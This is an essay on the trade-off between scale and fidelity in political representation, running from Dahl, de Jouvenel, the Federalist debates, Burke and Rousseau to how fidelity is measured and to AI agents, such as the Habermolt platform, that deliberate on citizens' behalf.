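# Scale and fidelity in political representation when AI agents speak for citizens

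## Why it is hard to represent many people accurately

Political representation means bringing a person's views or interests into a decision when that person is absent. Members of parliament do this for their voters, as does a tenant who speaks for a whole building at a meeting with the landlord. People want representation to have both scale and fidelity, which are hard to achieve together. Scale is how many people and decisions a process covers. Fidelity is how closely what a representative says or decides in someone's name matches that person's views. One legislator can represent hundreds of thousands of people but cannot know what each of them thinks about each bill. Twenty people around a table can find out what the others think, but their discussion leaves out everyone else.

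For several years researchers have been trying to solve this old problem by letting software speak or vote for people who are absent. A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it hold a conversation, summarise a document or draft an argument. An AI agent is such a model given instructions, a memory and access to other software, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describe a public platform they built, on which each user's agent interviews the user and then deliberates with other people's agents. They say elections cover millions of people but give them little say between votes, while citizens' assemblies hear people out but seat only a few dozen. Whether agents can do better depends on the source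 of the difficulty, much of which is a shortage of time.

### The limit of attention

Suppose a million people, the population of a large city, each want two minutes to say what they think of a proposal. Hearing them one at a time would take about 33,000 hours, or 3.8 years of listening day and night. That is most of a parliamentary term for a single question.

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) calculated how long a meeting would last if everyone spoke for ten minutes. Ten committee members would need an hour and forty minutes, and a hundred villagers would need two eight-hour days. Ten thousand citizens, the upper end of what was typical for a Greek city-state, would need more than two hundred such days. Dahl added that most people at a town meeting do not want to speak, often because someone has already made their point. But the few who do speak then represent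 the rest, so even an open meeting involves representation, and nothing ensures that the speakers resemble the people who stay silent.

The French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel described the problem in general form in *The Chairman's Problem* (1961). A chairman who wants to treat n participants equally in a meeting of length m gives each of them m/n. In a three-hour meeting, twelve people would get a quarter of an hour each, but 5,400 people, about the turnout de Jouvenel assumed for a great Athenian assembly, would get two seconds each. The chairman therefore has to start from the shortest time in which a person can make a real argument, k. The number of speakers is then s = m/k, which does not depend on the size of the assembly. If k is a quarter of an hour, twelve people can speak in three hours, which leaves three quarters of the members silent in an assembly of 48 and 449 out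 of every 450 silent in an assembly of 5,400.

Lengthening the meeting does not make the principle workable. Giving each of the 5,400 a quarter of an hour would take 150 nine-hour days, and few would still be listening at the end. De Jouvenel imagined a conscientious radio producer who offers ten minutes of airtime to anyone who asks. The audience drifts off, so the late speakers get equal time but fewer listeners. Listeners have limited attention, and a better microphone or a faster network does not add to it. Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, allowed that electronic communication might remove the obstacle of distance but called the limits set by time "inexorable".

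Vlahos argues in *Why Millions Can Deliberate* that the main obstacle is how modern societies organise time, with democracy left to the hours after work, rather than the number of people. This seems right for deliberation in small groups. A million people meeting simultaneously in groups of ten could each speak for two minutes and finish in twenty. But each person would hear only nine others, and someone would still have to convey the results of 100,000 conversations to the decision-makers. More free time helps much less with these problems. Even with one paid eight-hour day a month for listening, a citizen would hear only 2,880 of the million two-minute speeches in a year.

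### How many representatives are enough

In a direct democracy, citizens decide on laws themselves instead of through representatives, but only some of them can take part in the discussion. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, notes that about 6,000 people could fit into the meeting place of the Athenian Assembly, at a time when Athens had between 30,000 and 60,000 male citizens. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote. A modern referendum is not limited by the size of a meeting place, because people can vote without taking part in a discussion. Everyone may vote, usually yes or no, on a question somebody else has worded.

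When people elect representatives, the problem becomes how many to elect, which Americans argued about when they debated their Constitution in 1787 and 1788. The draft gave the House of Representatives 65 members at first, and later no more than one for every 30,000 inhabitants. *Brutus III*, a New York newspaper essay by an Anti-Federalist, as opponents of the draft were called, argued that representatives should resemble the people so closely that a stranger could judge the country's character from theirs. Brutus, as the writer called himself, described the representatives as "the sign" and the people as "the thing signified". He thought such a resemblance required a larger House. New York would send six men, and he did not believe that any six could know the wants of its farmers, merchants and mechanics. He also expected that only the rich and well connected would be conspicuous enough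 to win a seat in so small a body, leaving the House ignorant of the middling classes in particular.

The reply came in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays signed Publius. Scholars generally attribute the essays on this question to James Madison. In *The Federalist 56*, he argued that a representative needs to know only the circumstances his powers affect, which for Congress were mainly commerce, taxation and the militia. He wrote that if the largest state were divided into ten or twelve districts, each member would know every local interest that mattered in his district. If a state's affairs were perfectly uniform, one member from any part of it would be enough.

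Brutus and Madison both appealed to the British House of Commons, which had 558 members for about eight million people. Brutus calculated that this gave one member for roughly 14,000 people, more than twice as many members per person as the draft American constitution allowed. Madison excluded half the members because tiny electorates chose them and they tended to serve the executive. That left one member for every 28,670 people, close to the American ratio. He also observed that the defects of British law had little to do with Parliament's ignorance of the people.

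At a deeper level, Brutus and Madison disagreed about whether representatives should convey people's feelings and opinions, as Brutus wanted, or relevant facts, as Madison did. A few people can report the facts about a large, fairly uniform district, but opinions vary from one neighbour to the next. Madison conceded that the states would need fuller representation as people moved from farming into other trades and the states grew more varied.

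Madison did not think that adding members would keep improving an assembly. In *The Federalist 55* he wrote that sixty or seventy men are safer holders of power than six or seven, that six or seven hundred are not proportionally safer, and that with six or seven thousand the reasoning ought to be reversed. Even an Athenian assembly of Socrateses "would still have been a mob". In *The Federalist 58* he added that the more numerous an assembly is, the fewer people actually direct it, because a skilled orator has most power over a crowd of poorly informed members. De Jouvenel's formula supports a weaker claim, that the number of speakers stays the same as the assembly grows, so their share of the membership shrinks. Madison's further claim that the number itself falls rests on his low opinion of large gatherings.

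Population growth has since made both men's worries harder to dismiss. Congress fixed the House at 435 members in 1911, which the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, calculates is now about one for every 700,000 people. At one for every 30,000, the House would have more than 10,000 members, well beyond the size at which Madison thought adding members became counterproductive. At the present ratio, a member would need almost forty years of eight-hour days, with no days off, to give each constituent ten minutes. Dahl saw the irony that a country with too many people to govern by assembly also has too many for citizens to have more than slight contact with the people they elect.

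### What a representative owes the represented

Even a representative who knew what every constituent wanted would have to decide whether to obey them. Edmund Burke gave the classic answer in November 1774, just after he was elected as one of the two members for Bristol. His fellow member had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke granted that constituents' wishes should have great weight and that a member should always put their interest before his own, but he refused to give up his own judgment. He argued that laws ought to come out of discussion, and that if voters settle a matter beforehand, the decision precedes the debate and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

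Later political scientists called the two roles "delegate" and "trustee", terms Burke himself did not use. A delegate does what the represented person asks, while a trustee does what the trustee judges best for that person. Suppose voters in a steel town want lower tariffs, and their member learns in committee that the proposed cut would close the town's mill. A delegate votes for the cut and a trustee votes against it, and each can claim to have represented the town accurately. So no one can judge how faithful a representative has been without knowing which role the representative had. A trustee is also harder to check, because a vote against the voters' stated wishes may come from good judgment or from neglect, and voters can't tell which from the vote alone.

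Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected to both roles. In *The Social Contract* (1762), in the chapter *Deputies or Representatives*, he argued that lawmaking is an act of the people's will and that a will cannot be transferred to someone else, because it is "either the same, or other". Deputies may act as stewards and prepare laws, but a law is void unless the people have ratified it in person. He wrote that the English are free only while they are electing their parliament. His objection is separate from Brutus's complaint about resemblance, and better-informed deputies would not answer it, because even a perfect guess at the people's will is not an act of that will. Rousseau acknowledged that he did not see how a people could keep exercising its sovereignty unless the city was very small. He did allow representation in the executive, which only applies laws that the people have made.

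### Parties, polls and mini-publics

Most voters today choose between parties, each of which offers its policies as a bundle. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, but a ballot with two parties offers only two of them. Someone who agrees with a party on seven of the ten questions will probably vote for it, and the party will then claim a mandate for all ten. Parties make the choice manageable for people with little time and let voters know roughly what they are getting. Fishkin points out that party discipline also leaves legislators few occasions to vote as Burke wanted, according to their own deliberation.

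Opinion polls ask about issues separately. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. The margin of error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of people asked, so a poll of a thousand people is accurate to within about three percentage points, whether in a city or in a country of 300 million. Such a poll estimates the spread of opinion in the whole population, but not what any particular person outside the sample thinks. Respondents also answer only what the pollster asks, and many have never thought about it before.

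Mini-publics, small groups of citizens who study an issue and make recommendations, are meant to fix that last defect. Their members are usually picked by lot. The idea also comes from Athens, where, after democracy was restored at the end of the fifth century BC, a panel drawn by lot had to hear a day of arguments for and against a proposal before it could become law. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed a modern version called the Deliberative Poll, which questions a random sample before and after balanced briefings and small-group discussion. According to CASBS's *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy*, organisers have used it 150 times around the world. In a 2011 poll in Japan, participants' support for privatising the pension system fell from 69% to 29%.

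That result also shows a limit of deliberative polling. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* quotes Fishkin as saying that a deliberative poll "models what the public would think" if it had a better chance to weigh the question. The poll therefore estimates an opinion that most of the public does not hold. A Japanese voter who favoured privatisation but was not in the sample would find its verdict a poor match for her own view, however well the organisers had chosen the participants. Almost no one takes part, since in a country of 300 million the chance of a seat among 500 is one in 600,000.

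### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin describes these trade-offs as a "trilemma of democratic reform" between political equality (everyone's view counts the same), mass participation, and deliberation (people weigh the arguments before they decide). He claims that familiar institutions that secure any two of these tend to undermine the third. A random sample that deliberates treats people equally, since each has the same chance of being chosen, but it leaves almost everyone out. Large open meetings combine participation with discussion, but those who attend are unrepresentative of the population because only some people have the time or zeal to come. Mass voting gives everyone an equal part, but one vote among millions hardly ever changes the result, so voters have little reason to study the question.

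This is a generalisation about existing practice, and Fishkin does not treat it as proof of impossibility. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a Deliberation Day, a public holiday on which citizens would be paid to discuss the issues in local gatherings across the country. The plan relies on many small groups talking at once, the only arrangement that avoids the limit in de Jouvenel's formula. It would be expensive, and no country has tried it.

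The trilemma only partly overlaps with the trade-off between scale and fidelity. Participation is close to scale, but a process can cover people who do nothing. A member of Congress acts for 700,000 constituents, including those who never vote, whom Fishkin would not count as participants. Fidelity is not one of the trilemma's three goals, and deliberation can lower it if it is measured against what people thought beforehand, as in the Japanese case. Equality is also separate from fidelity, because a process could record every person's opinion perfectly and then give some opinions ten times the weight of others. An AI agent that spoke accurately for each of a million absent people would score very well on scale and fidelity, but on Fishkin's terms it would not increase participation, since none of the million would have taken part in the discussion.

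## What scale and fidelity mean and how they are measured

Scale can mean the number of people a process covers, the number of decisions, how often it collects people's views, or how much detail it collects about each person. For example, a national referendum settles one question for many people, while a member of Congress represents many people on hundreds of bills.

Habermolt, the platform that Low and Duys built, covers few people but many decisions. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, counted 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. A village meeting might draw as many people. But the average agent had given about fifteen opinions, while a mini-public usually studies one issue. Each user sets how often the agent looks for new deliberations to join (its "heartbeat"), and need not be aware of most of them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*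 (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, likewise suggests that agents could let people contribute to many more discussions than they could attend.

The more decisions an agent joins, the less its user can usually tell it about each one. If someone talks to an agent for an hour a month and the agent joins sixty decisions in that time, it gets one minute of conversation per decision and has to infer the rest. Low and colleagues compared 906 opinions submitted to Habermolt by how agents had produced them. Only 33 followed an interview on the topic, while agents wrote 766 from memory without involving the user, and agents hosted outside the platform submitted the other 107. Most of Habermolt's reach therefore depends on how well an agent can guess what its user thinks about something they have never discussed.

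### What an agent can be faithful to

An agent can be faithful to a person's choices, to how strongly she holds them, to her reasons, or to the judgement she would reach after reflection, and it can succeed at one of these while failing at the others. Suppose Ana, a shopkeeper, tells her agent that she opposes a bus lane on her street. The agent votes no, which matches her stated choice. But when the council asks residents to divide up a transport budget, the agent might exaggerate how much she cares about the street compared with bus fares. It might tell other residents' agents that she dislikes buses, when she is worried about deliveries to her shop. And it might keep voting no after the council publishes a plan with loading bays that would have changed her mind.

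Researchers usually measure fidelity to choices by counting how often representatives' votes match those of their constituents. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2024) compared 4,094 votes by American state legislators on 32 laws with the results in their districts of later referendums on the same laws. The legislators had voted with the district majority 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Matsusaka thinks agreement is probably higher on ordinary legislation, because citizens had gathered signatures to challenge all 32 laws. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time.

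Agreement with a majority is easier than agreement with a particular person. If every district split 60–40, a legislator who sided with the majority 66% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen voter only 53% of the time. For a personal agent, which has only one person to match, 53% is a low bar.

Counting agreement issue by issue also gives a different answer from comparing overall ideology. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, imagines a district with five voters and five issues, where every voter holds a mix of liberal and conservative views but the majority is liberal on each issue. Suppose each voter is liberal on three issues and each issue has three liberal supporters. A legislator who always votes liberal agrees with all five majorities and with 15 of the 25 individual opinions, yet looks more extreme than any of her constituents on a left–right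 scale. A legislator who votes liberal three times and conservative twice matches the voters' average score exactly, but agrees with only 13 of the 25 opinions and opposes the majority on two issues. An AI agent given only the description "moderate" could likewise match its user's overall ideology while misrepresenting their views on individual issues.

A budget shows strength of feeling in a way that a yes-or-no vote cannot. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policy statements, but the simulated people the agents represented were satisfied with almost anything. The researchers switched to budgets so that a gain for one priority meant a loss for another. On AI and privacy, for example, agents divided 100% of the money among consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data. The similarity of two budgets is 100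 minus half the sum of the differences between their shares for each priority. If Ana wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, half their sum is 20, and the similarity is 80.

That sounds high for a budget that ignores her priorities, so a similarity score means little without a baseline such as an even split. Anthis and colleagues also used the score to measure influence, by comparing what a person wanted with what the group decided. Comparing Ana's budget with the one her agent asked for would measure fidelity.

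Reasons are harder to score than votes, since two people can give the same reason in different words. Reasons matter most when a proposal changes. Ana and a neighbour who thinks buses waste public money both oppose the lane, so a tally of votes doesn't show that their reasons differ. Once the plan includes loading bays, Ana supports it but the neighbour still doesn't. An agent that gets Ana's first vote right but misunderstands her reason will probably get her next vote wrong.

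The judgement a person would reach after reflection is the hardest to measure, because usually nobody observes it. Matsusaka says that a legislator represents citizens by voting as they would have voted if they were informed about the law. He treats referendum results as an approximation of that informed vote, since a campaign gives voters information and something to decide. He notes that early polls on ballot measures predict the final vote poorly. An agent that acts on a prediction of what its user would think has become a trustee. If Ana's agent predicts that she would support the bus lane once she learned about the loading bays, and votes for it before she has heard about them, she will reasonably suspect a malfunction.

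### One person and the whole population

A process can reproduce the spread of views in a population without representing each person's views faithfully. If a poll of 1,000 people finds 60% support for a policy, that figure is probably close to the national one. But if the poll is used to guess whether any one person outside the sample supports the policy, the best guess is yes, which will be wrong about four times in ten.

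Giving everyone an agent does not remove the problem. Suppose Ana opposes the bus lane and Ben supports it, but Ana's agent votes yes and Ben's votes no. The total is still one vote each way, but both people have been misrepresented. Now suppose 1,000 people support the lane by 600 to 400. If the agents of 400 supporters vote no and the agents of all 400 opponents vote yes, the result is still 600 to 400, although 80% of the votes are wrong. Conversely, agents that vote correctly for 97 people in every 100 can overturn a 51–49 majority if their mistakes all affect the majority's votes, which is why correlated error matters so much when many agents vote.

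Weissberg (1978) drew this distinction in *Collective vs. Dyadic Representation in Congress*. He called the match between one legislator and that legislator's district dyadic representation, and the match between Congress as a whole and the American people collective representation. He concluded that citizens probably get better representation than studies of individual legislators suggest, because a member from another district may vote the way a voter wants when the voter's own member does not. That may be enough for someone who cares only about which laws pass. But Weissberg's collective measure would count Ana and Ben's swapped votes as perfect representation.

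The two goals sometimes conflict. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) models a planner who allots seats to parties and counts misrepresentation within districts and across the state as separate losses. If 40% of voters in each of ten equal districts back party A, giving the party no seats suits the majority in every district but leaves 40% of the state's voters without a member from the party they back. Giving it four seats matches the statewide vote, but four districts then have a member whom most of their voters opposed. The best number of seats depends on how much weight the planner puts on the statewide loss.

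Measures of diversity also can't show whether each opinion matches its user's views. To test whether agents on Habermolt expressed their users' distinct views, Low and colleagues converted each opinion into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and calculated how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithful representation. Unusually similar opinions are a warning sign, but the average would stay the same if every opinion in a deliberation were assigned to the wrong user.

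### Judging an agent by the outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a Google DeepMind study (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025), formally defines an agent as representing an individual if the decision process yields the same outcome as it would with that person present.

They considered and rejected a simpler standard, that the agent should be a clone that says whatever the person would say in every situation. They thought this too strict, because much of what people say, such as their choice of phrase, has no effect on the decision. They also thought it incomplete, because small differences in what an agent says can compound over several rounds of discussion. Their measure therefore compares the results of the whole process:

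gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] with the people present, E[Q(ω)] with agents in their place )

Here τ is the decision rule, ω is the outcome, and Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant. E is the average over chance events, and L is the size of the difference between the two averages. A gap of zero means perfect representation. Two differently worded group statements count as the same outcome if the participants value them equally. The maximum makes the gap the largest difference across a class of decision rules, and whoever applies the definition has to choose that class.

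That choice matters a lot for a lone dissenter. Suppose 99 people at a meeting favour a proposal and Carl opposes it. Under majority rule, the proposal passes whether Carl's agent votes no, votes yes, abstains or tosses a coin. If majority rule is the only rule in the class, all of these agents count as perfect representatives of Carl under the definition, including the one that votes against his wishes.

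Adding other rules to the class exposes the error. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 to Carl if the proposal fails and 0 if it passes. If the class includes a lottery in which the meeting draws one ballot at random and follows it, Carl's own vote gives him a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting his way, worth 0.01 on average. The agent's yes vote gives him nothing, so the gap is 0.01. If the class also includes a rule that proposals need unanimous support, Carl's vote would block the proposal and the agent's would let it through, so the gap rises to 1, the largest possible, even though the agent hasn't changed. A town that uses only majority rule could reasonably test its agents under that rule alone, but it would then never detect the error.

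One could instead count the tally as part of the outcome. A vote of 99–1 then differs from a vote of 100–0, and Carl loses something if he cares about having his dissent on record. The definition permits this, but in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment the outcome was the text of a group statement. When they replaced one participant's comments with a model's, an automated judge rated the final statement about equally close to the original whichever model they used, probably because the AI mediator tended to disregard outlying comments. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest basis for calling an agent faithful is the endorsement of the person it represents.

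### How many legislators a country needs

Without agents, a few people have to represent many, and scholars have tried to calculate how many representatives are needed. In 1972 Rein Taagepera proposed that a parliament should have roughly as many members as the cube root of the population. *Size of National Assemblies* (Margaritondo, 2021) sets out the reasoning. If a country has P people, a share a of whom are politically active, and a parliament with S seats, each member has aP/S active constituents to communicate with. The parliament also has about S²/2 pairs of members who might talk to each other. Taagepera assumed that parliament works best when these two numbers are equal, which gives S³ = 2aP. If half the population is active, S is exactly the cube root of P, or about 669 for a country of 300 million.

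Margaritondo, a physicist, noticed that this compares one member's constituents with the conversations of the entire parliament. Counting the conversations per member gives about S/2 instead of S²/2, which changes the cube root to a square root. The same country would then need about 17,300 members. Margaritondo also sees no evidence for the assumption that the two kinds of communication should balance. When he fitted a curve to Taagepera's data without fixing the exponent in advance, he got 0.45, give or take 0.03. For 300 million people, a difference of 0.03 in the exponent multiplies or divides the recommended size by 1.8.

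Auriol and Gary-Bobo (2012), in *On the optimal number of representatives*, derive a square-root rule from a different starting point. They treat legislators as a random sample of citizens, so each extra seat improves the estimate of what the public wants but costs money. In a simplified version of their argument, the sampling error is v/S, where S is the number of seats and v measures how much opinions vary. All P citizens bear the consequences of that error, and each seat costs c, so the total loss is Pv/S + cS. The loss is smallest when S = √(Pv/c). The same sampling error affects more people in a large country, which justifies paying for more seats. AI agents might change the calculation by making seats cheaper. If a seat cost one ten-thousandth as much, the best number of seats would be a hundred times larger.

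Real parliaments grow somewhat more slowly than the formula implies. VoxEU's *The More the Merrier?*, an earlier summary of the research, reports that across 111 countries the number of legislators rises roughly with the population to the power of 0.4. On that pattern, the United States would have 807 legislators across both houses instead of 535, and France would have 545 instead of 898. Because this pattern comes from existing parliaments, it describes their usual size, not necessarily the best one. The summary also reports that countries with more legislators than predicted have more red tape and perceived corruption, but this correlation cannot establish that the extra legislators cause either.

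The answer becomes much larger if the aim is to get decisions right. Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, assume that each question has a correct answer, that people differ in how likely they are to find it, and that a country can pick its most competent citizens to vote on it. Adding less competent members can still improve decisions. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. If the colleagues are each right only 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. New members help as long as they change more close votes from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Revel and colleagues prove that the best congress contains between about 17% and 50% of the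 population, or at least about 51 million people in a country of 300 million.

Most of the benefit comes well before that point. In an example from *A Mathematical Model for Optimal Decisions in a Representative Democracy* (Magdon-Ismail and Xia, 2018), voters' chances of being right range from 45% to 52%, and a House of 435 is 20% less accurate than the best achievable. A House five times as large, with 2,175 members, comes close to the best. Revel and colleagues note that when the earlier model includes the cost of a larger congress, the best size is smaller and grows only with the logarithm of the population. The benefit of adding members in these models also depends on members making their mistakes independently. A congress can also be accurate without being faithful, since experts could answer every question correctly while sharing few of the public's views.

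### A proportional guarantee from a few simulations

In simulation-augmented generation, an AI system answers a contested question, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service, by consulting simulations of people from the relevant population and combining their answers into one reply. The simulations are a simulated public, because the people being simulated have no say over the answers. Running millions of simulations for each question would be slow and expensive. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) prove that a small number of simulations can proportionally represent the whole population, in a formally defined sense.

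Suppose six residents say what they want on a vacant lot, and a report has room for three of their answers. Four want a park, one wants parking and one wants housing. Proportionality gives one place to every 6/3 = 2 residents, so the four who want a park are entitled to two places. K-means, a common method of grouping data, would pick one answer from each cluster, giving the one supporter of parking as much space as the four supporters of a park.

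In general, for n people and k places, if a group of at least ℓn/k people all value the same unchosen answer at t or more, the chosen answers must include at least ℓ that are each valued at t or more by at least one member of the group. This requirement is weaker than it may sound, because an answer counts even if only one person in the group values it that much.

Kraiczy and colleagues satisfy the rule with a kind of auction. Every resident starts with one unit of money, and a place costs n/k, here two units. The procedure gradually lowers the standard for an acceptable answer until the people who accept the same answer can together afford a place for it. The four park supporters buy two places immediately. The other two residents have one unit each, so they can buy the last place only for an answer they both accept. If each prefers the park to the other's idea, the third place also goes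 to the park. The report then mentions neither parking nor housing, although a third of the residents wanted something other than a park.

Under this standard, a group needs a quarter of the population to be sure of one of four places. In one of the study's examples, about 80% of simulated Americans agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to weigh ethical or political factors. The dissenters made up less than a quarter, so they were not guaranteed a place. Random selection and k-means both included dissenting answers, and both violated the standard by leaving too few places for the majority.

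A few answers can therefore be enough because the guarantee applies only to large groups, and large groups also show up in a random sample in roughly the right proportions. The number of people to simulate is

n = (1/2ε²) × ln(2kN/δ)

where N is the population, ε is the extra share of the population a group needs before it has a claim, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a world population of 8 billion, ten places, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.04, the formula gives about 9,000 simulations. (The study gives this figure for ε = 0.03, for which its formula yields about 16,000.) A country of 300 million would need about 8,000, so a population 27 times larger requires only about 1,000 more. A sample does lose some precision. A group now needs 14% of the population to be sure of one place in ten, and the answer it gets may suit its members less well than the one they agreed on.

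Even 9,000 simulations are too many to run for every question. Kraiczy and colleagues show that the system can choose the ten people first and run only their simulations. If each simulation gives the answer its person would value most, choosing first selects the same ten people as running every simulation and choosing afterwards. In practice, a model that takes less compute has to predict the position each simulation would take.

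Real simulations make errors, which weaken the guarantee. Kraiczy and colleagues represent views and answers as directions in space and measure disagreement as the angle between them. An answer's value to a person is the cosine of that angle, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite. Let β be the widest angle between any member of a group and the answer the group agrees on, α the largest error of any simulation, and η the largest error of the cheaper model's predictions. The group is then guaranteed its share of answers within an angle of β + 2α + 4η of at least one member. The table gives this angle for a group whose members are all within 20° of an answer they share.

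| Largest simulation error | Guaranteed value with perfect predictions | Guaranteed value with predictions up to 5° off |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 10° | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 20° | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.17 | −0.17 |

These are minimum values, and a group may do better. But with simulations up to 30° off and predictions up to 5° off, the guarantee no longer rules out answers that every member of the group dislikes. Because α is the error of the worst simulation, one very poor simulation weakens the guarantee for everyone.

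Calculating α requires knowing what the real people prefer. Kraiczy and colleagues tested their method on simulations of 310 Americans who had taken part in an online discussion of campus protests, and of Reddit users who give strangers personal advice. The method met the proportionality rule more often than k-means or random selection for every number of places from three to ten, although its success rate fell as the number of places rose. They treated each simulation's answer as the person's true view, which sets α to zero. The results therefore show that a few simulations can represent the other simulations, but not how well any simulation matched the person it simulated.

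## How personal AI representatives work and the argument for them

Researchers have used AI to bring more views into a decision in three ways: simulating people, as Kraiczy and colleagues did; helping the people who attend; and giving each person an agent that attends in their place and can be corrected afterwards.

### Three uses of AI

In AI-mediated deliberation, people take part themselves while AI summarises their views or drafts common statements. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that legitimate decisions come from reasoned exchange. In their British experiments, groups of up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language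 model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the most promising ones. The participants then ranked these, criticised the winner and ranked revised statements. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended less divided than they began. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted vote did most to win people's endorsement. The machine therefore already contains a small simulation of its participants, but they are present and can overrule it.

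*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes the scholar Volpe's objection that designing a system to maximise agreement rests on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Several of the machine's developers take a broader view of its purpose in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They suggest that a useful statement might set out what a group agrees on and what it still disputes, as an agenda for the next discussion.

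Polis, an older open-source system, does not produce a joint statement. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups people who vote alike. Suppose a town is split over parking, but most people on both sides agree that the station needs somewhere to lock bicycles. Polis can show that agreement without anyone having to negotiate. Language models could summarise much larger volumes of such input, although *Agora* (2026) notes worries about bias, misrepresentation and too few people having too much power over interpretation.

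Both systems can process far more contributions than a human facilitator could. But each participant still has to write a contribution and come back to read the result. A person who spent 15 minutes on each of Habermolt's 140 deliberations would need 35 hours.

Simulating the public takes none of the public's time. Low and Duys name three companies, Artificial Societies, Simile and Aaru, that build digital twins of individuals or whole populations to predict how they will behave. A council could use such twins to find weaknesses in a proposal before publishing it. But a resident cannot correct her twin if it is wrong or if she has changed her mind since the company collected her data. Having an owner doesn't make an agent a representative either. On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people only watch, every agent belongs to someone, but nothing ensures that its posts reflect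 that person's views.

AI-delegated deliberation tries to combine the reach of a simulation with the control people have in a mediated discussion. The agent acts while its user is away, and the user can inspect and change what it said. Its weakness is that the agent makes its mistakes while the user, who is best able to spot them, is absent. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, would let AI translate, summarise and prompt people to reflect, but not speak for them. They are even wary of AI that writes consensus statements rather than finding agreement among statements people have written.

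### How Habermolt works

On Habermolt, a user's agent starts by interviewing them in a chat, and the questions it chooses can affect the answers. Low and Duys give the example of a deliberation on banning social media for children under 15. The same parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

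The agent saves what it considers worth keeping in a memory, a plain text document that it uses in every deliberation. Nadia can then send it to a particular deliberation, and it will first interview her on that topic. She can instead have it check the open deliberations on a schedule and join those for which it judges its memory of her sufficient. Users can also connect an agent they run themselves with OpenClaw, a separate agent program. That agent may use a different language model and take notes differently.

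When the agent joins, it writes a short opinion expressing how Nadia would see the issue. It can read everyone else's opinions, and if it finds an important position missing, it can propose a candidate statement for the whole group to adopt. Every agent then ranks all the candidate statements. The software combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time.

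Suppose nine agents have to choose between a ban, a rule requiring parental consent, and no new law. Four rank them in that order. Three prefer no new law, then consent, then a ban. Two put consent first, then no new law, then a ban. Consent beats the ban by five to four and beats no new law by six to three, so it wins, although only two agents put it first.

Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose the nine agents had ranked the same three statements like this:

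| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban | Consent | No new law |
| 3 | Consent | No new law | Ban |
| 2 | No new law | Ban | Consent |

The ban now beats consent by six to three, consent beats no new law by seven to two, and no new law beats the ban by five to four, so the majorities form a circle. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its smallest majority. The ban beats consent directly, with a strength of six. Consent can reach the ban only through no new law, by majorities of seven and five, so that chain has a strength of five and the ban ranks above consent. The ban also ranks above no new law, because the chain from the ban through consent has a strength of six and no new law's direct victory has a strength of only five. The ban therefore wins. In a circle of three,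 the method in effect disregards the narrowest majority.

The method always produces a result, but Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that can favour bland statements. The result also stays provisional unless the person who started the deliberation closes it. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Low and colleagues consider the middle an unbiased starting point, and each agent can move the statement at its next scheduled check. Until then, the result depends partly on placements made by the platform rather than the agents.

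Nadia can rewrite her opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the platform then recalculates. She can also edit the agent's memory of her, which affects everything it does afterwards. Habermolt sends her a weekly email because she may not know which deliberations the agent has joined. A language model compares each action she has not yet reviewed with the agent's memory of her and estimates the risk that the action misrepresents her. The email lists the riskiest action first, with a link to the page where she can change it.

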